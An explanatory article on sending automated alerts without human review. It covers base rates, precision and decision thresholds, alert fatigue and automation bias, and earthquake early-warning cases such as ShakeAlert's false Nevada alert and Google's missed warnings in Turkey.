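# Automated alerts without human review: alert fatigue, human override and validation

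## What an automated alert is and how its errors are counted

An automated alert is a message that software sends when the data it monitors suggest that someone should act on something that has happened or is about to happen. A household smoke alarm is a simple example. Larger systems warn of earthquakes, hospital patients getting worse, guns in school corridors, fraudulent benefit claims, incoming missiles and software flaws. All of them make two kinds of mistakes, sending alerts when nothing is wrong and missing real problems. Whoever runs such a system has to decide whether a person should review each alert before it goes out. Review will catch some false alerts, but it costs money, takes time and occasionally stops a true one.

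Engineers, doctors, weather forecasters and psychologists have each worked on this decision, mostly under different names. Their results fit together fairly well.

### From sensor to action

Suppose a railway puts a camera at a level crossing to find people on the track. The camera is the sensor. It sends images to a detector, which is software that analyses data to determine whether a given kind of event is happening or about to happen. The detector gives each image a score, a number that rises with the likelihood that a person is there. If the score is above a threshold the railway has chosen, the detector issues an alert. The alert is a message, perhaps with the picture attached, sent to a recipient such as the driver of the next train. The driver's response, braking or carrying on, is the action.

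The railway can move the threshold without touching anything else. A lower one will find more people, and also more foxes and carrier bags.

A person can intervene at three points in this process. The first is review before delivery, where a controller could look at each picture and stop the alert before the driver sees it. If the alert goes straight to the driver, the driver can look along the line and decide to ignore it. The driver then has an override, meaning the power to disregard, cancel or reverse the system's message or action. Afterwards, an auditor might check how many of last month's alerts were true, and where a system makes accusations against people, an appeal body can cancel the result.

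These places differ in what the person knows and can still prevent. The controller has one picture and perhaps a queue of others. The driver can see the track but has only seconds to act. The auditor has all the evidence and no time pressure but cannot undo a stop, though an audit may get the threshold changed. Sending alerts without review removes only the controller's check. The driver may still be able to override the alert and the auditor may still examine it later, so "no human review" can describe very different arrangements.

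### Counting the errors

Four numbers describe how a detector performs. Sensitivity is the share of real events for which it issues an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases for which it issues one. The base rate is how common the real event is among all the cases examined. Precision is the share of alerts that are true; medical papers call it positive predictive value. The first three determine precision:

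precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% examines a million cases, of which 100 are real events. It issues 95 true alerts and misses five events. It also issues false alerts for 1% of the 999,900 harmless cases, or 9,999 in total. Its precision is therefore 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%.

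Harmless cases outnumber real events by so much that, even though only a small fraction of them are flagged, there are more false alerts than correct ones. This isn't a fault in the detector, since the same software has a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the cases are real events.

People find this hard to see, and the mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins. In his example, a small office network logs a million records a day, about 20 of which are traces of an intruder. Even if the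 detector caught every trace, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be true, and he doubted that anybody could build one that accurate.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, also concluded that most warnings from a good collision detector in a car will be false, because collisions are so rare.

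For rare events, precision therefore depends far more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. In the worked example, raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value instead increases precision to 8.7%.

The other way to raise precision is to have a person review the alerts before they are sent. Suppose a reviewer forwards 98% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, and spends two minutes on each alert.

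| Per million cases | No review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts delivered | 95 | about 93 |
| False alerts delivered | 9,999 | about 200 |
| Real events for which no alert arrives | 5 | about 7 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 32% |
| Reviewers' time | none | about 336 hours |

Precision rises more than thirtyfold, but two in three alerts are still false. This improvement takes about eight weeks of one person's full-time work and causes two real events to be missed.

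A detector's error rates have to be established by validation, which means showing, against evidence independent of the detector, how often its alerts are true and how many events it misses. Following up alerts gives the precision, but a missed event leaves no alert to follow up, so sensitivity has to be measured from another record, such as accident reports. A useful method is the silent trial, in which the operator runs the detector on live data and records its alerts without delivering them. A silent trial has the real base rate, which a balanced test set lacks, and it doesn't interrupt anyone. But because nobody receives the alerts, it cannot show how recipients will behave.

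A predictive model also has to be tested on patients who weren't used to build it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a statistician who takes 500 patients, one in ten of whom has the condition of interest, and builds a model from 20 columns of random numbers. Tested on those same 500 patients, the model will typically score about 0.70 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but on new patients it would be no better than guessing.

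### When an alert is worth sending, and when it is worth checking

A precision of 0.9% sounds hopeless, but whether it is depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the event behind an alert is real. Let C be the cost of a false alert, and L the loss that a true alert averts, net of whatever the response itself costs. Sending the alert then gains pL on average and loses (1 − p)C. It is worth sending when

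pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

If a false alert costs $10 and a true one averts a loss of $2,000, an alert is worth sending when its probability of being true is above 10/2,010, or about 0.5%. The average alert in the worked example is above this threshold.

Medical researchers derived the same rule decades ago for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula with B in place of L and H in place of C. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that practising doctors have not widely adopted the model, because its thresholds have seemed implausibly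 far from the ones they apply. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer people's values from the thresholds they use. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and any organisation that sets a threshold makes the same kind of choice.

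Weather forecasters have their own version of this rule, which Roulston and Smith (2004) apply to Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. When six villagers run up the hill, each loses an hour of work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. (Roulston and Smith write the rule as C/L, because their L is the whole loss and the villagers pay C whether or not there is a wolf. The answer is the same.) If the chance were just over 10% every time he shouted, nearly nine in ten shouts would be false even though he was following the rule correctly.

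The threshold applies to each alert, whereas precision is an average over all alerts, including those well above the threshold. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, where forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a 10% threshold means that 45% of warnings are false, not 90%. The term "false alarm rate" also has two meanings. Roulston and Smith use it for the share of warnings that turn out false, while Axelsson uses it for the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. In the worked example, the rate would be 99% by Roulston and Smith's definition and 1% by Axelsson's.

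Now add the reviewer. Review before delivery pays when

cost of the false alerts it prevents > reviewers' cost + losses from delay + losses from true alerts that reviewers wrongly stop.

If the $10 and $2,000 figures stay the same and reviewers earn $30 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1 an alert. These prices are invented, but they show how the costs and benefits trade off. Without review, the detector averts $190,000 of losses and causes about $100,000 of false-alert costs, for a net gain of $90,000. Reviewers save $98,000 by preventing about 9,800 false alerts, but they cost about $10,000 in wages and another $3,800 for the two true alerts they stop. If delay does no harm, review nearly doubles the net gain, to about $174,000.

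The delay term can reverse this. Once waiting for the reviewer destroys more than about 45% of a true alert's value, the railway, hospital or school does better to send every alert without review. If waiting destroys all of the value, as when an earthquake warning arrives after the shaking has started, review is not worthwhile, however accurate or inexpensive the reviewer is.

A system can also send only some alerts for review. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for a doctor who could order a further test before deciding on treatment. The test becomes worth doing at the lower threshold, and at the higher one the doctor should skip it and treat. Human review is a test of this kind. With the prices above and no harm from delay, an alert with less than a 0.06% chance of being true is not worth two minutes of review, and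 one with more than about an 18% chance should go out without review. Only alerts in between need a reviewer. This approach requires scores that behave like probabilities, and a detector's score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the alert is true.

Software can sometimes do part of the reviewer's work by waiting before it acts on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the problem that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait.

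I think the weak point in this arithmetic is that C and L usually fall on different people.

False alerts burden the people who receive them, while missed events are blamed on whoever built or ran the detector. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a commentary's claim that developers of medical software hesitate to remove even useless alerts, because a court might hold them liable if a patient was then harmed without a warning. A developer worried about liability will set the alert threshold lower than is best for everyone else.

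### Crying wolf and trusting the machine

A false alert can do damage beyond the cost C, which is all we have counted so far. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response among people who receive many alerts, most of them useless. Its worst effect is on the response to true alerts. According to PSNet, clinicians who have learned to dismiss meaningless warnings dismiss critical ones too. Much of the research comes from hospitals, but the idea is much older. In Aesop's fable, the villagers ignore the boy's true alarm because his earlier ones were false.

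Psychologists called it the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) has chapters on how the pacing of warnings and the probability of the threat affect it, and one on trying to regain credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that the base rate of dangerous conditions is usually so low that even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold has low precision, and operators therefore respond slowly or not at all. In their laboratory study, people mostly reacted fast when 39% or more of the warnings were true, and clearly slowed down when only 25% were.

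In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures, disuse and misuse. Disuse is neglecting a machine that could help. They thought false alarms were a common cause, often because designers had set the threshold without considering the base rate. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is a form of misuse.

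Alert fatigue and automation bias cause opposite errors. A driver with alert fatigue may ignore an alert about a real person on the track, while one who trusts the system too much may make an emergency stop for a carrier bag. Measures against one problem can worsen the other, since a more precise detector gives people less reason to ignore its alerts but also less practice in doubting them.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, made a different distinction, between two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting when an alert comes, and reliance is taking no precautions while there is no alert. In theory, false alerts should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance.

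The experiments support this only in part. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, had 60 students look for a digit in blurred images, each preceded by a red cue (an alert) or a green cue (no alert). The accuracy of the green cues did not affect compliance with the red ones. But when a quarter of the red cues were false, participants also stopped relying on the green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no such effect of false alerts on reliance in four experiments, so the question is open.

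In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students ran a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged faulty containers while they did other work. Every group had a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 40%. The researchers changed only the base rate of faulty containers, so that precision ranged from 10% in one group to 90% in another. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. The group with 10% precision ended up answering about 16% of its alarms, while the groups with 70% and 90% precision answered nearly all of theirs.

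The 16% response rate was close to the right policy, so it should not be read as a failure of attention. Participants gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so C equalled L and answering an alarm was worthwhile only if it had more than a 50% chance of being true. Participants had no way to tell true alarms from false ones, so when precision was below 50%, the best policy was to ignore every alarm. If anything, people answered too many. In each of the groups with precision of 50% or less, one participant obeyed every alarm, even in the group where nine in ten were false.

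In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against the raw data, which took extra time. Most of them did, even at 10% precision, and the cry-wolf effect largely disappeared. Making the check more laborious changed little, but adding a third simultaneous task led to two kinds of failure, depending on precision. At 10%, many alarms again went unanswered, and at 70%, most participants obeyed the alarms without checking.

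Someone who habitually ignores alerts risks missing the next true one, whereas dismissing a particular false alert after looking at the evidence is the purpose of an override. A log of overrides doesn't distinguish between the two. At a precision of 0.9%, about 99% of alerts are false, so someone who dismisses 99% of them may be exercising perfect judgement or may not be looking at all. The only way to find out is to check which alerts they dismissed.

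The reviewer who checks alerts before delivery is as prone to fatigue as anyone. In the worked example, a reviewer who rejected every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. The pass rates of 98% for true alerts and 2% for false ones are assumptions about how a person performs over 10,094 nearly identical decisions, and they need validation just as the detector does. If the reviewer lets through 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, precision drops from 32% to about 4%.

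Adding a person does not always help. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, participants would have scored better by following the cues alone than they did by combining them with what they saw themselves. Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response where more than half of alarms are true and nobody can check them, since people will obey anyway. Where fewer than half are true and a miss would be disastrous, they recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm. Both recommendations take discretion away from the operator. The cases on missile alarms and aircraft cover how well people use that discretion when the stakes are real.

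Fatigue also changes when a warning should be sent. Roulston and Smith assume that the share of people who act on a warning falls as the warning threshold falls. In their simplest version the two are equal, so a forecaster who warns only at 80% gets 80% of people to respond. When acting costs almost nothing compared with the potential loss, the standard rule is to warn even at a very low probability, but the best threshold in their model is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. They concede, though, that the true relationship between threshold and response is poorly understood. Raising the threshold also cuts costs by less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, because people then respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever occur.

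### The case for sending alerts unreviewed, and the case against

The first argument for sending alerts without human review is speed. Software can issue a warning while a reviewer would still be opening the image, and some dangers leave no more time than that. Software can also process millions of cases, more than any staff could read, apply the same threshold at all hours, and keep working when a thousand alerts arrive at once and would overwhelm reviewers. Each of these advantages can be measured. An evaluation can check how many seconds were saved by skipping review and whether recipients could use them. It can also check whether the volume was beyond human capacity or only beyond the budget, and whether the software stayed consistent when conditions changed or made the same mistake everywhere.

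The argument against sending alerts without review starts with the people who have to bear the 9,999 false ones. An evacuated classroom or a demand for money that nobody owed is much worse than a $10 nuisance. Recipients who get too many false alerts may stop responding, and then the true alerts lose their value too. It is also harder to establish who is responsible for a mistake. A reviewer who approved an alert can explain why. Without a reviewer, the vendor can blame the customer's threshold, the customer can blame the software, and the recipient can blame the alert. So in each case it matters who had the power to stop a wrong alert, whether they had the time and evidence to use it, and who bore the consequences when they did not.

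## Earthquake warnings sent with no human check

Earthquake early warning is the standard example of an alert that nobody has time to review. The software acts only after a fault has started to slip, when it tries to warn people before the shaking reaches them. This can work because phone and internet signals travel much faster than waves through rock, as the Google seismologist Mostafa Mousavi explains in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), an interview about the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela. People often get a few seconds of warning and occasionally more than a minute.

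### How many seconds there are

An earthquake sends out fast, usually weak P-waves (primary waves) and slower S-waves (secondary waves), which do more of the damage. P-waves travel through rock at about 6 km (3.7 miles) a second, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026). S-waves travel at about 3.6 km a second, judging by the arrival times that ShakeAlert (2025), the warning system for the US West Coast, predicted for towns at different distances from one epicentre (the point on the surface above where an earthquake starts).

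Detection uses up some of this time. The P-waves have to reach several sensors, and the software then has to estimate the earthquake's location and size. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that Google's phone-based system sent its first alert 8 seconds after the start of a magnitude-6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. For a magnitude-5.7 earthquake in Nevada, ShakeAlert (2024) recorded a first message at 16.3 seconds. The table allows an assumed 3 seconds more for the message to reach a phone and does not account for the earthquake's depth.

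| Distance from epicentre | S-waves arrive after | Warning if the alert goes out at 8 s | Warning if it goes out at 16 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 8 s | none (3 s late) | none (11 s late) |
| 60 km | 17 s | 6 s | none (2 s late) |
| 150 km | 42 s | 31 s | 23 s |

The people nearest the epicentre, who usually get the worst shaking, get the least warning or none at all.

A reviewer who looked at the data for ten seconds would use up all the warning time at 60 km and a third of it at 150 km, even with the faster detector. The two-minute review in the last section's worked example would delay the alert until 131 seconds after the earthquake began, when the S-waves would already be about 470 km away. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) note in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that scientists and emergency managers decide together on most public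 warnings of natural hazards, but have no time to approve earthquake warnings.

Human review would not help much even if it were instant. A large rupture can take more than a minute to run along its fault, so after eight seconds a reviewer would have the same few seconds of data as the software and could not know how big the earthquake would get.

### From seismometer to phone

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert with universities and local emergency services in California, Oregon and Washington. ShakeAlert has issued public alerts since October 2019 and has nearly 1,700 stations, according to Graff (2025) in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*. It also receives data from neighbouring states, since an earthquake in Nevada can shake people in California.

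The process starts when a station registers something that looks like a P-wave. Lorries and building work often shake seismometers too, so one station is not enough. Jeff McGuire, ShakeAlert's chief scientist, says in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that the system needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 km apart, before it can issue an alert.

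Software then estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, using algorithms described in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026). EPIC treats the earthquake as a single point, FinDer estimates the extent of the fault that has broken, and GFAST-PGD uses measurements of how far the ground has moved. An equation then predicts the shaking at each place from the magnitude and the distance to the earthquake. The usual scale for shaking is Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI), which describes effects on people and buildings. At MMI 3 a few people upstairs may notice the shaking, and MMI 5 is moderate shaking.

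Each delivery channel has its own threshold for sounding an alert on a phone. Wireless Emergency Alerts, the federal system that also carries Amber Alerts for missing children, sends alerts to areas where ShakeAlert expects at least MMI 4, if the estimated magnitude is at least 5.0. The MyShake app has a lower threshold and sends alerts for "weak" shaking. Apple's and Google's phone software receive the same data and apply their own rules. Machines can also respond to the data, for instance by slowing a train before the shaking arrives, an example Minson gives in PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*.

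The first estimate can be far off. In December 2024 a magnitude-7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California, where ShakeAlert has few stations nearby. According to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, EPIC produced its first solution after 15 seconds, with an estimated magnitude of 5.6. The estimate would probably have been less accurate without a spurious early trigger at one station, which happened to keep the estimated location, and therefore the magnitude, closer to the true values.

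The opposite error occurred in China in August 2026, when a magnitude-4.7 earthquake struck Yibin in Sichuan and the Institute of Care-life, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu, sent out an alert for magnitude 7.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the institute's sequence of estimates: 7.7 at five seconds, 6.4 at six and 3.7 at seven. The alert caused panic among many users, and the institute apologised. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the false alarm. But S-waves travel about 7 km in two seconds, so a two-second delay would leave people in a ring around every real earthquake without a warning, and in a bad earthquake those people are in serious danger.

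### The earthquake that did not happen

At 8:07 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025 (8:06 in the agency's later post), ShakeAlert issued a message about a nonexistent magnitude-5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada. The message predicted moderate shaking in Carson City within about 7 seconds and light shaking in Reno within about 12.

The message went out through Wireless Emergency Alerts, MyShake and the phone operating systems. Phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles from the supposed epicentre, received the instruction "DROP! COVER! HOLD ON", according to the Reuters report in KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*. Even in Sacramento, much closer to the supposed epicentre, the predicted shaking was only "weak". FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports that thousands of people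 received the alert, and USGS was waiting for a count from phone companies.

USGS explained the false alert on 13 January 2026 in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery*. Five seismometers near the California–Nevada border had sent data that the processing centre wrongly identified as one earthquake. For three of them, the fault was in the communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's data centres. The fourth was broken. The fifth, in a town, was triggered by local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter.

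ShakeAlert's software has safeguards against bad signals of this kind, but USGS says they "proved insufficient in this case". Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps run ShakeAlert, told Graff that the system should have discarded the bad data. Earlier findings from the Nevada Seismological Laboratory had pointed to a faulty power supply at one station. USGS did not say in January which safeguard had let the readings through.

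Requiring several stations to agree before a warning is sent works well against false triggers from lorries, because a lorry shakes one station but not the next one, 20 km away. It is less reliable when stations share equipment, because one fault can then trigger several of them. Suppose each station has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false trigger in any given few seconds (an invented figure). If the stations fail independently, the chance that a particular four do so together is 1 in 10 quadrillion. But if three of them depend on one communications link that fails just as often, a link fault and a false trigger at the fourth station are enough, and the chance rises to 1 in 100 million, which is 100 million times as high.

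Staff checked this alert only after it had gone out. ShakeAlert has people on watch around the clock, and McGuire says they looked at the data, found the alert to be false and removed the event from the agency's web pages. Accounts of the timing differ. Graff reports that the event disappeared from the website moments later, Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reports that the agency cancelled the alert after several minutes, and FOX Weather gives roughly an hour. These may be different steps, since deleting a web entry is quicker than publicly cancelling an alert. On any of these timings, the correction came after people who had dropped to the floor had got up by themselves. The watch staff's override can correct the record and calm people down, but it cannot stop the alert from going out.

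The Washington Times (2025), citing MyShake, reports that this was ShakeAlert's first alert for an earthquake that had not occurred, after more than 170 alerts since 2019. Its precision is therefore about 99.4%, if every alert for a real earthquake counts as correct. Yaareb Altaweel, a USGS geophysicist, told Reuters that the agency's automatic system had overestimated magnitudes or depths before, and that the seismologist on duty had corrected them. People have also made mistakes. In 2023 MyShake woke its users at 3:19 a.m. with a test alert sent seven hours early, which a spokesman attributed to a mix-up over time zones.

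The political reaction was strong for one error in 170. Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five California members of Congress, wrote to the director of USGS to ask why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards validate unusual readings before an alert goes out, how the agency was working with local emergency managers, and what criteria decide whether the public gets an alert. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the error to federal staff cuts. The Department of the Interior replied that the cause was "purely technical". ShakeAlert's operations team lead, Robert de Groot, said that "Nobody dropped the ball". He was right in the sense that nobody pressed a wrong button, but people had decided how many stations must agree and which faults the software should look for.

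The first remedy was to disconnect some Nevada stations temporarily. This reduced the risk of another false alert, but presumably also the system's ability to detect a real earthquake in the same area. Real earthquakes do happen there. In December 2024 a magnitude-5.7 earthquake struck about 40 miles east of Carson City, and ShakeAlert's first estimate of its magnitude was correct. In January USGS said it was changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping alerts extremely fast. By September 2026 Nevada officials were planning their own statewide ShakeAlert network, according to 2 News Nevada's *Nevada plan aims to bring earthquake early warnings to the state*.

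### Two billion cheap sensors

Most countries with dangerous faults have no dense network of seismometers. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones instead. Every modern phone has an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the screen, which can register an earthquake if the phone is lying still. When a phone senses something like a P-wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google's servers.

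A single phone is a poor seismometer, so the servers look for many phones shaking in the same area. Google also compares the readings with a model of how seismic waves spread and sends an alert only if they match, according to Timmer (2025) in *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*. People who should expect light shaking get a "Be Aware" notification. The "Take Action" alert, for stronger shaking, fills the screen, makes a loud noise and overrides Do Not Disturb. Google's *Android early earthquake warnings* gives a minimum magnitude of 4.5 for both alerts.

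*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that Google's Android warning system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries. The system had issued alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, and only three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third.

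These errors resemble the one in Nevada. Thunder or a mass notification shakes thousands of phones at once, so the number of phones that detect shaking adds little evidence of an earthquake. Comparing the pattern of detections with a physical model can help, because sound crosses a city far more slowly than a P-wave. Google's team therefore improved its modelling of acoustic events after the storms.

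Google also surveys people who receive its alerts. In the results that Stogaitis and his co-authors report, 85% of respondents had felt shaking. The alert came before the shaking for 36%, during it for 28% and after it for 23%, so about half got it too late to prepare. The survey leaves out people who should have received an alert but did not. In Turkey in 2023, almost no one who should have received an alert got one.

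### Turkey, February 2023

A magnitude-7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, and another large one followed later that day. More than 55,000 people died, many of them asleep when their buildings collapsed. Google's system was live and detected both earthquakes.

Google's system estimated the first earthquake in Turkey at between magnitude 4.5 and 4.9, but its actual magnitude was 7.8. Magnitude is logarithmic, and a difference of 2.9 corresponds to more than 20,000 times as much energy. Because its estimate was so low, the system sent only 469 Take Action alerts, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. It also sent about half a million Be Aware alerts, which are quieter and would not have sounded on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. For the second earthquake, it sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under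 four million Be Aware alerts.

The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists the causes Google's researchers found. The software analysed too short a stretch of data, so it missed the full strength of the earthquake. It also included too many phones with unreliable readings. The Be Aware alerts made phones vibrate, which disturbed the sensors measuring the earthquake. Google has since changed all of this, and Be Aware alerts no longer make phones vibrate.

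The researchers then ran the revised software on the data from the first earthquake. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that the new version estimated magnitude 4.6 after 6.3 seconds, about as inaccurate as before, but reached 7.4 after 24 seconds. It would have sent Take Action alerts to 10 million phones, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and Be Aware alerts to 67 million.

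The re-run tested Google's revised software on the same earthquake that had prompted the revisions, so it has the same weakness as the statistician's test in the last section. The changes have plausible physical reasons behind them, but 10 million is still a best case. The April 2025 earthquake near Istanbul was a fresh test, and the system sent over 11 million alerts. However, that earthquake was much smaller, and the old software had failed on large earthquakes.

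In February 2023, the software failed to issue an alert in Turkey. Human review before delivery can stop a false alert, but it would not have helped in this case because there was no alert to review.

### When most alerts should be false

Minson and colleagues asked how accurate a faultless warning system could be if it had an earthquake's final size and location the moment the earthquake began. It would still make errors, because the shaking at a given spot typically differs from the best prediction by a factor of about two in either direction.

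They simulated 10 million earthquakes across California and considered a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20% of gravity, which is very strong shaking. The intuitive policy is to alert that user when the predicted shaking exceeds this level, which means the chance of damage is at least 50%. This policy alerts the user to only 28% of damaging earthquakes. Most of the rest are smaller or more distant earthquakes that happen to shake the user's location unusually hard. Each small or distant earthquake is unlikely to do this, but there are so many of them that the ones that do cause damage outnumber the large earthquakes. This is the base-rate problem from the last section in reverse.

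To find the best threshold, Minson and colleagues define r as the damage an alert could prevent divided by the cost of acting on it. If m is the number of missed events per correct alert and f the number of false alerts per correct alert, the share of preventable losses that the system saves is

(1 − (f + 1)/r) / (m + 1).

The bottom of the fraction is the number of damaging earthquakes per correct alert. The top subtracts the cost of every alert the user acts on, true or false. Taking cover under a desk is almost no trouble, so a person at home might have an r of 100. Minson and colleagues also imagine a printing business whose presses will jam in strong shaking, at a cost of $1,000, unless it spends $200 to shut them down, which makes r 5. Some of the savings in the table come from putting Minson and colleagues' published error rates into the formula, and are approximate.

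| Alert when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes with an alert | Alerts that are false | Losses saved, r = 100 | Losses saved, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

The householder does best in the bottom row, where about four in five alerts are false, but the printer would lose nearly all the benefit there. The C/(C + L) rule gives the same answer, because here it reduces to 1/r, which is 1% for the householder and 20% for the printer. For a nuclear power station, where an emergency shutdown costs over $250 million, Minson and colleagues doubt that these warnings are worth using.

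Lower thresholds also give people more time, as Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, had already found.

Minson and colleagues use "false" differently from the ShakeAlert record. They count an alert as false if a real earthquake's shaking stayed below the user's damage level. ShakeAlert's single false alert in more than 170 was for an earthquake that did not happen. A system can therefore have a precision of 99% by one definition and 21% by the other.

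### Do people put up with it?

The whole result depends on false alerts doing little harm. Minson and colleagues call dropping to the floor "essentially free" and suggest that unnecessary alerts might serve as drills. They also say that no robust research existed on what the public wanted from these systems. Their formula leaves out the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to alerts after repeated false ones.

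Much of the evidence since then supports their view. More than 1.5 million people answered Google's survey, and Stogaitis reports that 79% of those who received an alert but felt nothing still rated it very helpful. In *Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception*, Wang, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) studied 511 posts on X about the alerts for the April 2025 earthquake near Istanbul. Only 35 were negative about the system. Of these, 31 came from people who had expected an alert and got none, and four complained that the warning was too short.

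Neither study tests what happens after repeated false alerts. Wang and colleagues sampled people who had just been through a real earthquake and had chosen to post about it. Most of the researchers work for Google. The study also found that people who thought an alert was inaccurate overwhelmingly called it useless. They judged accuracy largely by whether the alert came before the shaking, a test that is hard to apply to a false alert because there is no shaking.

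The Bay Area is closer to a real test. On 24 June 2026 a magnitude-5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off alerts to well over a million people across northern California. Most of those in the Bay Area felt nothing. The first message gave the magnitude as 6.0. Barmann (2026), in *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert*, already sounds weary of the alerts. De Groot defended the low threshold, saying it gives people near the epicentre more time, and called the unneeded alerts good practice.

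Acting on an alert may also be riskier than Minson and colleagues assume. In videos from Venezuela, people ran outside when their phones sounded. Wang and colleagues report that at least 359 people were injured in Istanbul in April 2025, mainly through panic. Nobody has shown that the alerts caused any of those injuries, and the shaking alone could account for the panic. But running down a staircase is riskier than crouching under a table, and a riskier response lowers r.

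The assumption that people will tolerate false alerts still looks sound for a phone alert that arrives a few times a decade. In the PreventionWeb report, Minson estimates that a user who experiences two damaging earthquakes a decade would get about four false warnings in the same period. Laboratory studies of the cry-wolf effect gave people far more alarms than that in a single session. Nobody has yet measured whether people who have had ten false alerts still take cover at the eleventh. Institutions have been less tolerant of them than the public. One false alert led to a letter from Congress and to stations being taken offline, and an agency that expects such a response has a reason to set its alert thresholds higher than its users would want.

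### Checking the alerts afterwards

Unlike most automated alerts, earthquake alerts can be checked against a record of real events that is independent of the detector and complete within minutes. ShakeAlert automatically compares every message with the national earthquake catalogue. Its summary for the December 2024 earthquake lists the true location beside the estimated one, 5.1 km away. The summary for the false alert a year later, created five minutes after the first message, shows "Not available" in the same fields because the catalogue held no such earthquake.

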